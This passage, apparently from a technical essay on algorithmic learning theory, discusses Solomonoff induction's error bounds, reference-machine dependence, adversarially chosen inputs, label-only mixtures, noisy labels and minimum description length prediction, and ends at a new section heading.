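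For binary sequences, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this bound the best one can expect, because the learner can learn only one bit about the sequence from each answer. In general, the bound stays at K for larger alphabets too, because the sequence might use only two of the symbols. This rules out a general bound of K/20 for an alphabet of a million symbols, even though the learner could learn about 20 bits from each answer.

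### Random sources

If the source μ is random, the learner can't avoid mistakes, but its probabilities can approach the true ones. The proof again starts by summing the extra log loss of ξ compared with μ. The sum telescopes, and dominance bounds it by K(μ) + c bits, or (K(μ) + c) ln 2 nats.

Suppose the true probability of a 1 in some round is y, and ξ gives it probability z. The expected extra loss in that round, again in natural logarithms, is at least 2(y − z)². For example, if y is 0.5 and z is 0.6, the expected extra loss is 0.0204 and 2(y − z)² is 0.02. Summing over the rounds gives the bound Solomonoff proved in 1978, that the expected sum of (y − z)² is at most ½ K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Some versions of the bound add the squared gaps for both possible bits, which doubles it to K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant.

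For a source of 100 bits, the limit is about 35 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the learner's probabilities can be off by more than 0.1 in at most 3,466 rounds on average, and by more than 0.01 in at most about 347,000. The result holds only on average over the source's randomness. Chernov and colleagues note that the mixture's predictions may keep oscillating around the true probabilities on some sequences that count as random for μ, although these sequences have total probability zero.

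We can infer little about the number of mistakes from Solomonoff's bound. Hutter (2000), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that a predictor that knows μ might err in round t with probability 1/t², while ξ errs with probability 1/t. The first predictor then expects finitely many mistakes, because the sum of 1/t² is finite, while ξ expects infinitely many, because the sum of 1/t is infinite. The squared gaps between the two error probabilities still have a finite sum, as Solomonoff's bound requires.

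A different argument rules this case out. Let both predictors pick the bit they consider likelier, and let E_μ and E_ξ be their expected numbers of mistakes over T rounds. Hutter proves that

E_ξ − E_μ ≤ S + √(4·E_μ·S + S²),

where S is the expected sum of squared gaps for both bits, at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant.

For binary sequences, the proof is short. The learner can do worse than the informed predictor only in rounds where they pick different bits. If the informed predictor's bit has true probability y in such a round, the learner's extra chance of error is d = y − (1 − y). Since ξ assigns that bit a probability of at most 1/2, the round adds at least d²/2 to S. For a given S and number of disagreements Q, the total excess is largest when every disagreement has the same d, so it is at most √(2QS). Exactly one predictor is wrong in each disagreement, so Q is at most E_ξ + E_μ. Substituting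 this for Q and solving for E_ξ − E_μ gives the bound.

If the informed predictor never errs, the excess is at most 2S, or about 1.39K, which is slightly weaker than the direct bound of K. If the informed predictor keeps making mistakes, the excess may grow with the square root of their number, so the learner's error rate still approaches the best possible rate. Hutter also shows that the square root is unavoidable in general, because every predictor has classes of sources on which its excess essentially reaches the bound.

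### A game with two dice

Hutter's 2000 paper applies these bounds to a betting game with two dice. One die has four black faces and two white ones, and the other has two black and four white. In each round the dealer chooses a die by a fixed rule that the player doesn't know. The player stakes $3 on a color and gets back $5 if it comes up.

To make a profit, a player must lose fewer than 2/5 of the bets. A player who knows the rule bets on the more common color of the current die, loses one bet in three, and makes an average profit of 33 cents a round. A player who knows the probabilities but bets on each color as often as it comes up loses 4/9 of the bets, for an average loss of 22 cents a round.

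A learner who uses ξ to bet on the likelier color is guaranteed an expected profit after about 229K rounds, ignoring the constant, where K is the complexity of the dice and the dealer's rule together. If K is 20, this takes about 4,575 rounds. By then the informed player expects 1,525 losing bets and the learner at most 305 more, for a total of 1,830, which is exactly 2/5 of the rounds. After a million rounds, the informed player expects 333,333 losing bets and the learner at most 4,313 more. The bound on the learner's extra losses is then 14 times as large, but it has fallen from 6.7 per cent of all rounds to 0.43 per cent.

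The learner needs so many rounds because the dice are noisy. If the dealer's rule determined the color exactly, the learner would make at most about 20 mistakes in all.

Some errors are worse than others. In *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter (2001) proves a bound of the same form for any losses between 0 and 1, if the learner chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. In one example, carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.3 on a sunny day and 0.1 on a rainy one, while wearing sunglasses has a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The learner should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain is above 1/4. The losses may differ from round to round, but their maximum must be known. If the maximum is 1,000 instead of 1, the bound allows an excess loss of up to 2,000K ln 2 plus a constant, even when the informed predictor loses nothing.

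### Mistakes still to come

All these bounds count mistakes from the first bit, but a learner with a long history x may care more about the mistakes still to come. If x already contains most of the information about the source μ, there should be few of them. A natural guess is to bound them by replacing K(μ) with K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program that computes μ given x as an extra input.

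Chernov and colleagues prove that this is nearly right. After a history x of length l, the future log loss of the mixture exceeds that of μ by at most

K(μ|x) + K(l) + c bits,

whatever comes next. In the proof, they construct a predictor that copies the mixture for l rounds and then starts a new vote, with weights that depend on x. The mixture dominates this predictor too, but the predictor's program has to contain the number l, which adds K(l) to the bound.

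The new bound can be much smaller than the original. Suppose each symbol is a color image of 512 by 512 pixels, and the same image appears in every round. A typical random image of this size takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound allows millions of mistakes. After one image, K(μ|x) is close to zero and l is 1, so the new bound allows only a constant number.

The K(l) term can't be dropped, as shown by a source that prints l zeros and then ones forever. After exactly l zeros, the description "as many zeros as there have been so far, then ones" identifies the source, so K(μ|x) is tiny. The mixture, however, has only the zeros to predict from. The histories "l zeros, then a one" exclude each other for different values of l, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and the mixture can't give the switch a high probability at every l. It gives the next 1 a probability of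 at most about 2^(-K(l)), and therefore loses about K(l) bits in a single round.

The problem with K(μ|x) is that a program can use the length of the history x to describe μ. After one more zero, the same program would describe a different source. A learner goes through every length in turn, and nothing distinguishes the length at which the switch occurs.

Chernov and colleagues therefore define a stricter conditional complexity, which counts a program only if it computes the same source from x and from every longer history that begins with x. This lets them replace K(l) with the complexity of the rounded-up randomness deficiency, log₂(M(x)/μ(x)). The deficiency measures how untypical the history is of the source. It matters because the original bound is an average over histories, and the mixture can predict badly after rare ones without affecting the average much.

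For example, suppose a sequence repeats a block of n zeros followed by a one. A program can read n from the first block, and its answer stays the same as the history grows. After the first block, the earlier bound on future loss is about K(n), while the stricter version gives about K(K(n)). If n is a typical number near a million, K(n) is at least about 20, and a number near 20 takes only 9 bits in the small code for integers.

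Like the non-uniform bounds above, these don't tell the learner when it can stop worrying, and no program can compute the complexities in them.

### Every computable predictor fails somewhere

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for learning from experience. Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its prediction in each round and writing down the bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The result is a computable sequence on which the predictor never converges. If the predictor names the likelier bit, and the construction uses the same rule for ties, the predictor is wrong every time.

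The sequence is also simple if the predictor is. A program that generates it needs only the predictor's program and a few instructions, so its complexity is at most that of the predictor plus a constant. A predictor of 10,000 bits therefore never stops making mistakes on a sequence for which the universal mixture makes at most about 10,000. The mixture can't be computable, because the same argument would then apply to it.

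M is not computable, but a program can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The estimate never falls, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x. The predictions are harder to approximate because each one is a ratio of two such numbers, and the ratio of the estimates can move up or down as both rise.

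Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing ones until the approximation showed that the next 1 had a probability above 1/2, then writing a zero, and repeating these steps forever. Each run of ones would eventually stop, because a sequence that ends in endless ones is computable, and the mixture learns it. The whole sequence would therefore be computable, yet the mixture would give infinitely many of its zeros a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the bound. Giving predictors the power to solve the halting problem doesn't remove these limits, because the same arguments then apply to everything computable with that power.

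Solomonoff did not regard the mixture's incomputability as a practical obstacle. A 2009 abstract on his website's page *Abstracts of Selected Publications* states that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". On this view, the mixture is an ideal that a predictor gets closer to with more computing power.

Sterkenburg replies that no computable approximation succeeds on every computable sequence, which is the property that made the ideal attractive. The advice to approximate also excludes almost no computable predictor, since any of them counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and cutoff.

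*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds a quantitative reason for doubt. It measures the distance η between the mixture and an approximation by the expected extra log loss on sequences drawn from the mixture. However small η is, there are infinitely many sources for which some approximation within that distance has a total squared error of the order of K + η·2ᴷ. If η is about one millionth and K is 40, the second term is about a million. The approximation in the proof differs from the mixture only after histories to which the mixture assigns very low probability, so the differences hardly affect the average. But one particular source produces those histories with certainty. Closeness on average therefore doesn't guarantee the error bound that dominance gives, and a mixture with limited computation needs its own proof for the hypotheses it can run.

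### Which machine?

As with K itself, a bad choice of reference machine can make the additive constant in these bounds arbitrarily large. For example, if the first input bit is 1, one such machine prints a random sequence in which each bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.6. If the input starts with 1,000 zeros, the machine runs the rest as a program for an ordinary universal machine. It prints nothing for any other input. This machine is universal, so every theorem above applies to it.

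On the sequence 010101…, however, its mixture makes more than 700 mistakes in a row. The repeating source starts with weight 1/2 and gives each new bit a probability of 0.4, while all ordinary programs together start with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The ordinary programs can't change the mixture's prediction until more than 700 mistakes have reduced the repeating source's weight far enough.

Defenders of the method usually reply that the constant is finite, so enough data will overcome any choice of machine. This is true of the average log loss per bit, but Sterkenburg notes that the predictions of any two universal mixtures never come to agree on some sequences. If the source is computable, the predictions eventually agree, but this may take more rounds than anyone will play.

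One can also average over universal machines instead of choosing one. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives every universal machine a positive weight and takes the weighted average of their mixtures. Young proves that this produces exactly the same set of predictors as single universal machines do. Averaging therefore still leaves a choice to make, because someone has to set the weights.

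The construction is more useful when the learner has a collection of separate sequences from one source. After each sequence, the learner can shift weight towards the machines that predicted it well, which amounts to replacing its reference machine with a more suitable one. Its total extra log loss is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the machine that describes the source. If w is 1/1,024, the total extra loss is at most 10 bits, however many sequences there are. The loss can again be enormous if the starting weights are as badly chosen as the machine in the example.

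Ebtekar and colleagues offer a different defense of the method, in which the machine has access to all the information already at hand. They prove that if a rival predictor does much better than the mixture on some data, the rival's code must contain information about the data that the machine didn't have. A designer with only the machine's information therefore can't easily build such a predictor. The theorem doesn't single out one machine, because it has an additive constant of its own.

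Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity explains the method's success. The proof that the mixture converges uses only dominance, and one can write the same mixtures without mentioning short programs. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. But the weights matter for a mistake bound, because each hypothesis's weight determines the bound for that hypothesis.

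### An adversary who can compute the mixture

So far, the sequence has come from a program or a computable source. An adversary that can compute the mixture, or that sees each prediction before choosing the bit, can make every prediction wrong by choosing the less likely bit, as Cover's adversary does.

This doesn't contradict the bound, because the resulting sequence isn't computable and has no finite K. Its first n bits have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under ξ, so by dominance no program much shorter than n bits can print them. The adversary's strategy is easy to describe, but following it requires the mixture's predictions, which no program can compute.

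A sequence like this has no pattern that a computable predictor could exploit, so every computable predictor is wrong about half the time in the long run. The mixture's more likely bit is wrong every time. But the mixture also dominates the fair coin, so its log loss over n rounds is at most n bits plus a constant. Its loss is at least 1 bit in every round, so the excess over 1 bit per round has a finite sum. Its probabilities must therefore approach 1/2, which means the adversary is exploiting near-ties. If the learner chose each bit at random with the probabilities in ξ, and the adversary couldn't see the choice in advance, the learner would also be wrong only about half the time.

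Kusum studies a setting in which the learner can treat such an adversary as one of its hypotheses. The setting uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about whether a randomized machine prints 1 with probability above some threshold. That machine may consult the same oracle. If its probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. Machines with this oracle can compute a source that dominates every source they can compute, and they can also compute its predictions.

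Putnam's construction no longer produces a contradiction here. A machine can query the oracle for the bit to which the dominant predictor assigns higher probability and print the other one. But in each round where the oracle gives a definite answer, the predictor loses at least 1 bit more than a hypothesis that describes this machine. Dominance bounds the expected total of this excess loss, so the expected number of such rounds is also bounded. In the remaining rounds, the predictor assigns each bit a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle's randomness determines what the machine prints. Because the oracle is uncomputable, the predictor is still not a program that anyone could run.

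## When the adversary chooses the inputs

In the prediction game, the learner predicts only the labels, but Solomonoff's mixture predicts every bit of a sequence. To use the mixture in the game, we can write the inputs and labels as one sequence, x₁y₁x₂y₂…, with each input in a self-delimiting code, and ignore the predictions for the input bits. The mixture is then a joint mixture, in which every hypothesis has to account for the inputs as well as the labels.

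Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate the drawback with a learner that has to tell black-and-white films from color ones, given the video files. The labelling rule should be fairly easy to learn, but the standard bound depends on the length of a program for the whole sequence, including the films. If each film takes 8 billion bits and can't be compressed further, a sequence of 100 films has a complexity of about 800 billion bits, so the bound allows about 800 billion mistakes on 100 labels. An adversary that picks the inputs can make their complexity as high as it likes.

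A program for a random source of films doesn't have to contain any particular film, but it would probably still be very long if its probabilities were realistic. Bauwens and Kuznetsov doubt that "realistic" has a clear meaning here. A source that fills each file with coin tosses has a short program, but Solomonoff's bound is an average over what the source produces, and coin tosses practically never produce a film.

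The problem isn't only in the bound. A hypothesis in a joint mixture gains weight by predicting the inputs well, even if its labelling rule is wrong. Suppose each input is a single bit and there are two hypotheses:

- A treats the inputs as fair coin tosses and labels everything 0.
- B expects every input to be 1, and gives the label 0 for 20 rounds and 1 after that.

Hypothesis A starts with 1,000 times the weight of hypothesis B. The true rule labels everything 0, and the adversary always chooses the input 1. After 21 inputs, A has assigned the input sequence a probability of about one in 2 million, while B has assigned it a probability of 1. B therefore outweighs A by about 2,100 to 1, and the mixture confidently predicts the wrong label. If the learner weighted the hypotheses only by how well they predicted the labels, A would still outweigh B by 1,000 to 1.

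The universal mixture also contains a hypothesis that predicts every input will be 1 and every label will be 0, which limits the number of errors on this sequence. An adversary must therefore keep changing the input pattern to keep causing errors.

### A pattern inside an unpredictable sequence

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) raised the case mentioned earlier, in which every even bit repeats the one before it. Hutter wrote that any child would soon predict the even bits, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's mixture would.

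In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) considered a computable function that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. They proved that if its predictions on a sequence are always correct, the mixture's probability for the bits it predicts approaches 1, provided the learner rescales the probabilities. Their motivation was classification, where, for example, the inputs are images of characters and the labels are the characters' codes. The function must finish its computation on every history that occurs, so the proof doesn't cover a function that abstains by running forever.

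The rescaling matters because some histories leave almost all the weight with programs that print nothing more. We can build one by choosing a number n and approximating the weights from below. Whenever the approximation shows that one of the two possible next bits has weight above 2⁻ⁿ, we write the other bit. Each step discards at least 2⁻ⁿ of the weight, so the process must stop. The programs that print the resulting history have a total weight of at least about 2^(-K(n)), because n alone is enough to describe it. The programs that then print another bit have a total weight of at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ, which is far smaller when n is large. Without rescaling, the mixture gives both possible next bits a probability close to zero. Lattimore and colleagues string such histories together and double every bit. The resulting sequence has the repetition pattern, but the unscaled probabilities never converge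 on it.

Their proof of convergence looks at the programs that print a history x and then a bit that breaks the pattern. A computable function can detect the break, which marks the end of a finite string, so each of these programs also works as a self-delimiting program for that string. Their total weight is therefore at most a constant times 2^(-K(x)). The mixture's error is this weight divided by the weight of all programs that print x and then another bit, so up to a constant factor it is at most

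2^(-K(x)) / M(x0 or x1).

An unpublished 2010 note by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky shows that a ratio of this kind approaches zero along every infinite sequence. The argument doesn't show how quickly the ratio does so, and Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the errors have a finite sum bounded by a constant times the function's complexity.

### How fast the errors shrink

In October 2026, Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that no such bound exists, but that slightly weaker ones do. Let e be the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the wrong bit in a round where the pattern determines the bit. For any computable pattern with a program of k bits, and any exponent γ greater than 1, the sum of e^γ over all these rounds is at most a constant times k^(2γ) · 2^(γk). Because the sum is finite, the errors tend to zero, so this also proves convergence without the unpublished note.

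The bound is much smaller for classifiers, which are rules that give each input the label 0 or 1. If a k-bit program computes the classifier within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of e^γ is at most a constant times k^(1+γ) · (log k)^(2γ), whatever the inputs. The constant depends on the time limit and on γ. For squared errors (γ = 2) and k = 100, ignoring the constants, the general bound is about 10⁶⁸ and the bound for classifiers is about 2 × 10⁹.

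These bounds also limit the number of mistakes. A learner that predicts the likelier label errs only when e is at least 1/2, so each mistake adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squares. The joint mixture therefore makes finitely many mistakes with any such classifier, even on inputs as complex as films, although the proven upper bound on that number is far above k.

The plain sum of errors, with γ = 1, can grow without limit even for the rule that labels everything 0. For infinitely many N, there are inputs x₁ to x_N on which the sum is at least a constant times

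log N / (log log N)².

This rule has a fixed complexity, so no multiple of its complexity can bound the sum. But the growth is extremely slow. With base-2 logarithms, the expression is 1 when N is 65,536 and reaches 10 only when N has 299 digits. For a fixed pattern, Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove an upper bound that grows like (log N)² · (log log N)², so the exact rate is still unknown.

The plain sum is the expected number of mistakes for a learner that samples each label from the mixture's probabilities. On the worst inputs, this learner would keep making occasional mistakes forever, even though the correct label never changes.

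### The game behind the proofs

The proofs use a game from *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes…* (Andreev and Kumok, 2014). Alice and Bob play on an infinite binary tree whose nodes are histories. Bob has one unit of flow, which enters at the top. At each node he divides what arrives between the two branches, and he may hold some back for later. Alice places weights totaling at most 1 on the nodes. Both players may add to what they have placed but never take anything away. Alice wins if the sum of (weight ÷ flow)^γ along some path down the tree exceeds a target s.

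Alice's weight on a node represents the programs that print the node's history and then break the pattern. Bob's flow represents the programs that print the history and then any further bit. The mixture's error is therefore the weight divided by the flow. The players can only increase the weight and flow, because a program can only approximate these quantities from below.

A computable winning strategy for Bob gives an upper bound on the errors. If Alice ignores Bob and plays the mixture's weights as the approximation produces them, Bob's replies define a predictor whose program needs only the pattern and the strategy. If the pattern has complexity K, the mixture dominates this predictor with a factor of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the mixture's error at each node is at most about 2ᴷ times Bob's ratio. The bound for general patterns is therefore exponential in K. A winning strategy for Alice gives a lower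 bound in the same way, with Bob playing the mixture's weights.

If Alice had to place all her weight at once, Bob could divide the flow in proportion to the weight below each branch, and with γ = 1 no path would total more than 1. Alice does better by keeping some weight in reserve. In an example from Andreev and Kumok, she puts 1/4 on node 0 and 1/4 on node 00, and keeps 1/2. Bob has three possible replies:

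- If he sends less than 1/2 to node 0, the ratios at 0 and 00 are both above 1/2, so their sum is above 1.
- If he sends more than 1/2 to node 0, node 1 can never receive as much as 1/2. Alice puts her reserve there, for a ratio above 1.
- If he sends exactly 1/2 to node 0, he must pass all of it on to 00 to keep that path's total at 1. Alice puts her reserve on 01, which can now receive at most 1/2. The path through 0 and 01 then totals at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

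When γ = 1, Alice can reach any target by repeating such threats deeper in the tree. Andreev and Kumok use this to construct a single infinite sequence on which the ratios have an infinite sum. Bauwens and Kuznetsov calculate that paths of N levels are enough for a total proportional to log N. Their lower bound includes the factor (log log N)² because Alice's strategy depends on N, which weakens the mixture's dominance by a factor of 2^(K(N)). They keep this factor small by using only values of N that are easy to describe.

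When γ is greater than 1, Bob can win for some fixed target. For each whole number i, he looks for paths on which i(i + 1)2ⁱ nodes have a ratio above 2⁻ⁱ. When he finds one, he sends just enough extra flow down the path to lower the ratio of one of those nodes to 2⁻ⁱ.

Bob never runs out of flow. To show this, let a node's "uncovered" weight be the amount by which its weight exceeds 2⁻ⁱ times its flow. If Bob sends an extra flow of δ, he covers 2⁻ⁱδ at each of the i(i + 1)2ⁱ nodes, or i(i + 1)δ in total. Since Alice's weights total at most 1, Bob spends at most 1/(i(i + 1)) of flow on each i. These bounds sum to 1 over all i, which is the flow he has.

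Every path therefore keeps fewer than i(i + 1)2ⁱ nodes with ratios above 2⁻ⁱ. When γ = 2, the nodes with ratios between 2⁻ⁱ and twice that contribute at most 4i(i + 1)/2ⁱ to the sum, and these bounds have a finite total over all i. When γ = 1, the bound for each i is 2i(i + 1), which grows with i, so the argument gives no finite bound on the sum. Bob can hold Alice to a target of 268 when γ = 2 and about 57,000 when γ = 1.1, and the target grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

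### How the halving algorithm helps

The factor of 2ᴷ appears because Bob's strategy targets one pattern. With classifiers, he can play against all programs of fewer than k bits at once. He can do this because the time limit lets him run every program and supply a default label for any that takes too long. Without a limit, no algorithm could tell which programs eventually label every input.

There are nearly 2ᵏ such programs. If Bob played a separate game for each, he would have to divide his flow into that many parts, which would bring back the exponential factor. Bauwens and Kuznetsov reduce the number of games to k by using the halving algorithm's majority vote to group the histories.

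The construction starts with the empty history and follows both branches at every input bit. At each label, it follows only the branch given by most of the remaining classifiers. The histories it reaches form the first group. Any history that leaves the group by taking the minority label fits at most half as many classifiers as it did before that label. The construction then builds the next group in the same way, starting from the points where histories left the previous one. After k groups, every history that fits some classifier is in one of them.

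As a run proceeds, its history moves to a new group only when the true label differs from the majority label, which is when the halving algorithm would make a mistake. The history therefore passes through at most k groups. Inside a group, each history has only one expected label, so Bob can treat the group as a single pattern. He plays one game per group and gives each a share of the flow proportional to 1/k. This multiplies the ratios by about k and their powers by about k^γ, so the k games total about k^(1+γ).

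Bob's strategy now depends on k and the time limit but not on which classifier is true. He can round k up to a power of two, which takes very few bits to describe, so dominance adds only a power of log k to the bound.

The grouping works because the same bits are labels for every classifier. Two general patterns may determine different bits, so there is no common vote to follow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether general patterns also have a polynomial bound.

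### A mixture that predicts only labels

We can avoid these difficulties by using a mixture that never predicts the inputs. *On-line probability, complexity and randomness* (Chernov, Shen and colleagues, 2008) supplies the necessary theory. In one of its examples, nobody has a probability distribution for the text of newspapers, yet we would distrust a lottery if some rule could predict the winning numbers from the previous day's paper. A rule that derives them from the next day's paper would not be suspicious, since that paper may print the results. A predictor of labels should therefore be able to use every input so far but none of the later ones.

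An online semimeasure P assigns a number to each list of inputs and labels, with three conditions:

1. P of the empty list is at most 1.
2. Adding an input to the end of the list leaves P unchanged.
3. After any input, the values of P for the two possible labels add up to at most the value before the label.

P(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) is then the probability of the labels y₁ to yₙ if someone supplies the inputs x₁ to xₙ. We can picture a machine that reads x₁, tosses coins, prints a label, and only then receives x₂. A universal machine can pick one of these machines at random and simulate it. This produces a label-only mixture, which dominates every online semimeasure that a program can approximate from below.

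Bauwens and Kuznetsov use this mixture to prove the bound that the joint mixture lacks. Suppose a self-delimiting program of k bits computes the true classifier f, and let pₙ be the probability that the label-only mixture gives to the correct label in round n. As in the earlier proof for sequences, the summed error is at most the total log loss in natural logarithms:

(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p_N) ≤ ln(1/p₁) + … + ln(1/p_N).

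Each pₙ is the ratio of the mixture's values just after and just before the label. Inputs leave the value unchanged, so these ratios telescope as before, and the right-hand side is at most ln(1/V), where V is the mixture's value for the whole run.

It remains to show that V can't be too small. Consider the online semimeasure that adds up 2 to the power of minus the length for every self-delimiting program that has given all the right labels so far. Its value is always at least 2⁻ᵏ, because the program for f never drops out. The mixture dominates it, so V is at least 2^(-k-c) for some constant c, and

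(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p_N) ≤ (k + c) ln 2.

The summed error is thus at most k ln 2 plus a constant for every sequence of inputs, however long or complex, and this holds without a time limit on f. If k is 100, the sum is at most about 69 plus the constant. For the always-0 rule, the label-only mixture's summed error stays below a constant even on the inputs that make the joint mixture's summed error grow without limit.

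A learner that picks the likelier label, after rescaling, makes at most k + c mistakes. If it draws labels at random instead, its expected number of mistakes is at most 0.69k plus a constant. This holds even if the adversary sees the earlier draws, because the bound applies to whichever inputs the adversary chooses. The weighted vote already had this kind of guarantee because its hypotheses labelled inputs without having to predict them.

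The same proof fails for the joint mixture because the input bits also lower its value, so the ratios for the labels no longer cancel. Comparing the joint mixture with a predictor that copies it on the inputs and follows f on the labels doesn't repair the proof. Both have the same log loss on the inputs, so the mixture's loss on the labels would be bounded if it dominated this predictor. But the mixture is guaranteed to dominate only predictors that a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate the mixture's individual predictions that way. The lower bound for the always-0 rule confirms that the mixture doesn't dominate that predictor.

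*Subsequence Induction (draft)*, a post about prediction with limited computing time, has a different remedy that allows such copies. A program may predict only some of the bits, and wherever it abstains, the algorithm treats it as agreeing with the mixture. A program that predicts only the labels therefore keeps the same weight on the inputs. If it predicts every label with certainty and is always right, its weight grows by a factor of 1/p whenever the mixture gives the true label probability p. Since its weight can't exceed 1, the mixture's total log loss on the labels is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the program's starting weight. The post's algorithm works only under a condition on running times that the post describes as very restrictive, and the post doesn't include a proof.

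The label-only mixture has a guarantee even if no simple rule sets the labels. Chernov, Shen and colleagues define the online complexity of a run as the length of the shortest program that prints each label after reading only the inputs up to that point. They prove that the mixture's total log loss is at most this length plus twice its logarithm plus a constant.

This doesn't make the label-only mixture better on every sequence. Chernov, Shen and colleagues report an example by Andrei Muchnik in which the odd bits and the even bits are each random given all earlier bits, yet the sequence as a whole is not random. Without rescaling, if one label-only mixture predicts the odd bits and another the even bits, each can beat a fair coin by at most a constant number of bits of log loss, while the joint mixture's advantage over a coin has no upper limit. The joint mixture must therefore beat the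 label-only mixture by an unlimited amount on at least one half of the bits. This doesn't contradict the bound for classifiers, because no computable rule produces the bits of either half.

### Noisy labels

Labels can also be random. For example, someone who labels films by hand might mislabel 5 per cent of them at random. In *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, Poland and Hutter (2005) use hypotheses that assign probabilities to the possible labels for each input. They allow any mechanism to produce the inputs, and assume only that each label is drawn according to some hypothesis μ in a countable class. A hypothesis can also depend on the history, because the input can include it.

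The squared Hellinger distance measures the gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. It is the sum, over all labels, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. For every sequence of inputs, the expected total of these distances over all rounds is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of μ. Poland and Hutter state this bound for real-valued labels, such as temperatures, and the same argument works for a finite set of labels.

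The proof again uses log loss. On any inputs, the mixture assigns the labels at least w times the probability that μ does, so its total extra loss over μ is at most ln(1/w). In each round, the squared Hellinger distance is at most the expected extra loss. The ln(1/w) bound holds for every possible sequence of inputs and labels, so the adversary may even react to earlier labels, as long as it chooses each input before the label is drawn at random.

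The squared Hellinger distance is more sensitive than the squared gap in Solomonoff's bound when a label is very unlikely. Suppose μ has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so that ln(1/w) is about 69. If a label is impossible under μ but the mixture gives it a probability of 1 per cent, the distance is about 0.01, and this can happen in at most about 6,900 rounds on average. The squared gap is only 0.0001, so Solomonoff's bound allowed about 347,000 such rounds for a source of 100 bits. If μ is an exact rule, the distance is at least the probability of the wrong label, so these probabilities also sum to at most ln(1/w) on average.

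Poland and Hutter mainly study a learner that follows only the single best hypothesis, whose bound is exponentially larger. Both bounds require the class to contain a hypothesis with the true probabilities. If 5 per cent of the film labels are wrong at random, a class that includes the true classifier with 5 per cent noise meets this requirement. If an adversary chooses which films get the wrong label, the class may contain no such hypothesis, and then neither bound applies.

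## Following the single shortest explanation

A mixture consults every hypothesis in every round, which is expensive. Most practical learners select one hypothesis and predict with it alone. Minimum description length (MDL) prediction selects the hypothesis with the shortest total code for itself and the data so far. Describing h takes log₂(1/w(h)) bits, and encoding the labels with its help takes as many bits as its log loss on them, so the learner chooses the h that minimizes

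log₂(1/w(h)) + log₂(1/h(y₁…yₜ)),

where h(y₁…yₜ) is the probability that h gives to the labels so far. This is also the hypothesis with the largest current weight in the mixture, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, hypothesis.

Poland and Hutter say in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that much of machine learning approximates this procedure. Training a neural network to fit its data as closely as possible minimizes only the code length of the data. Adding a penalty for complex networks to prevent overfitting also accounts for the code length of the hypothesis.

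If every hypothesis gives definite labels, encoding the data takes 0 bits under a hypothesis that has always been right and infinitely many under any other. MDL prediction then follows the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

### Static and dynamic prediction

Static MDL uses the data so far to select one hypothesis, then predicts the next label with that hypothesis's probabilities. For each possible next label, dynamic MDL finds the shortest total code for the history with that label added. If that code is L bits long, the label gets a score of 2⁻ᴸ. Dynamic MDL then rescales the scores to sum to 1.

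Suppose there are two hypotheses, "always 0" with weight 1/4 and a fair coin with weight 3/4, and the first two labels are 0. The weights are now 1/4 and 3/16, so static MDL selects "always 0" and predicts 0 with certainty. Dynamic MDL gives the label 0 a score of 1/4, from "always 0", and the label 1 a score of 3/32, from the coin. Rescaling these scores to sum to 1 gives 0 a probability of 8/11, or about 73 per cent. The mixture gives it about 79 per cent.

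If the next label is 1, static MDL has an infinite log loss. Bounds for static MDL therefore use squared differences between probabilities, which stay finite. Static MDL is still the usual choice in practice because it needs only one search per round, while dynamic MDL takes almost as much computation as the full mixture.

### One rival at a time

Following a single rule can lead to many mistakes, as the class used earlier to introduce the halving algorithm shows. The true rule labels everything 0, and each of 1,023 rivals has one exception, in a different round. With equal weights, each rule takes 10 bits, so all the rules that fit the data so far tie for the shortest code. If static MDL breaks each tie by choosing the rule whose exception falls in the current round, it makes 1,023 mistakes.

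The basic bound limits the weighted vote to 10 mistakes, but here it makes at most one. In each round only one surviving rule predicts 1, and the others outvote it until only the true rule and one other remain.

Even without unlucky tie-breaking, static MDL has to make all 1,023 mistakes if rivals with earlier exceptions weigh slightly more than those with later ones and the true rule weighs least. Dynamic MDL can only give each label a probability of 1/2 in each of these rounds, even with equal weights, because the best rule for the label 0 and the best rule for the label 1 have equal scores.

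Each mistake by static MDL refutes the rule it was following, whose weight was at least w(h), the weight of the true rule h. The weights sum to at most 1 and h is never refuted, so static MDL makes at most 1/w(h) − 1 mistakes, whatever inputs the adversary picks. If h takes K bits, this bound is 2ᴷ − 1, compared with K for the vote.

| Length of the true rule in bits | Most mistakes, weighted vote | Most mistakes, static MDL |
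|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 40 | 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

### Random sources

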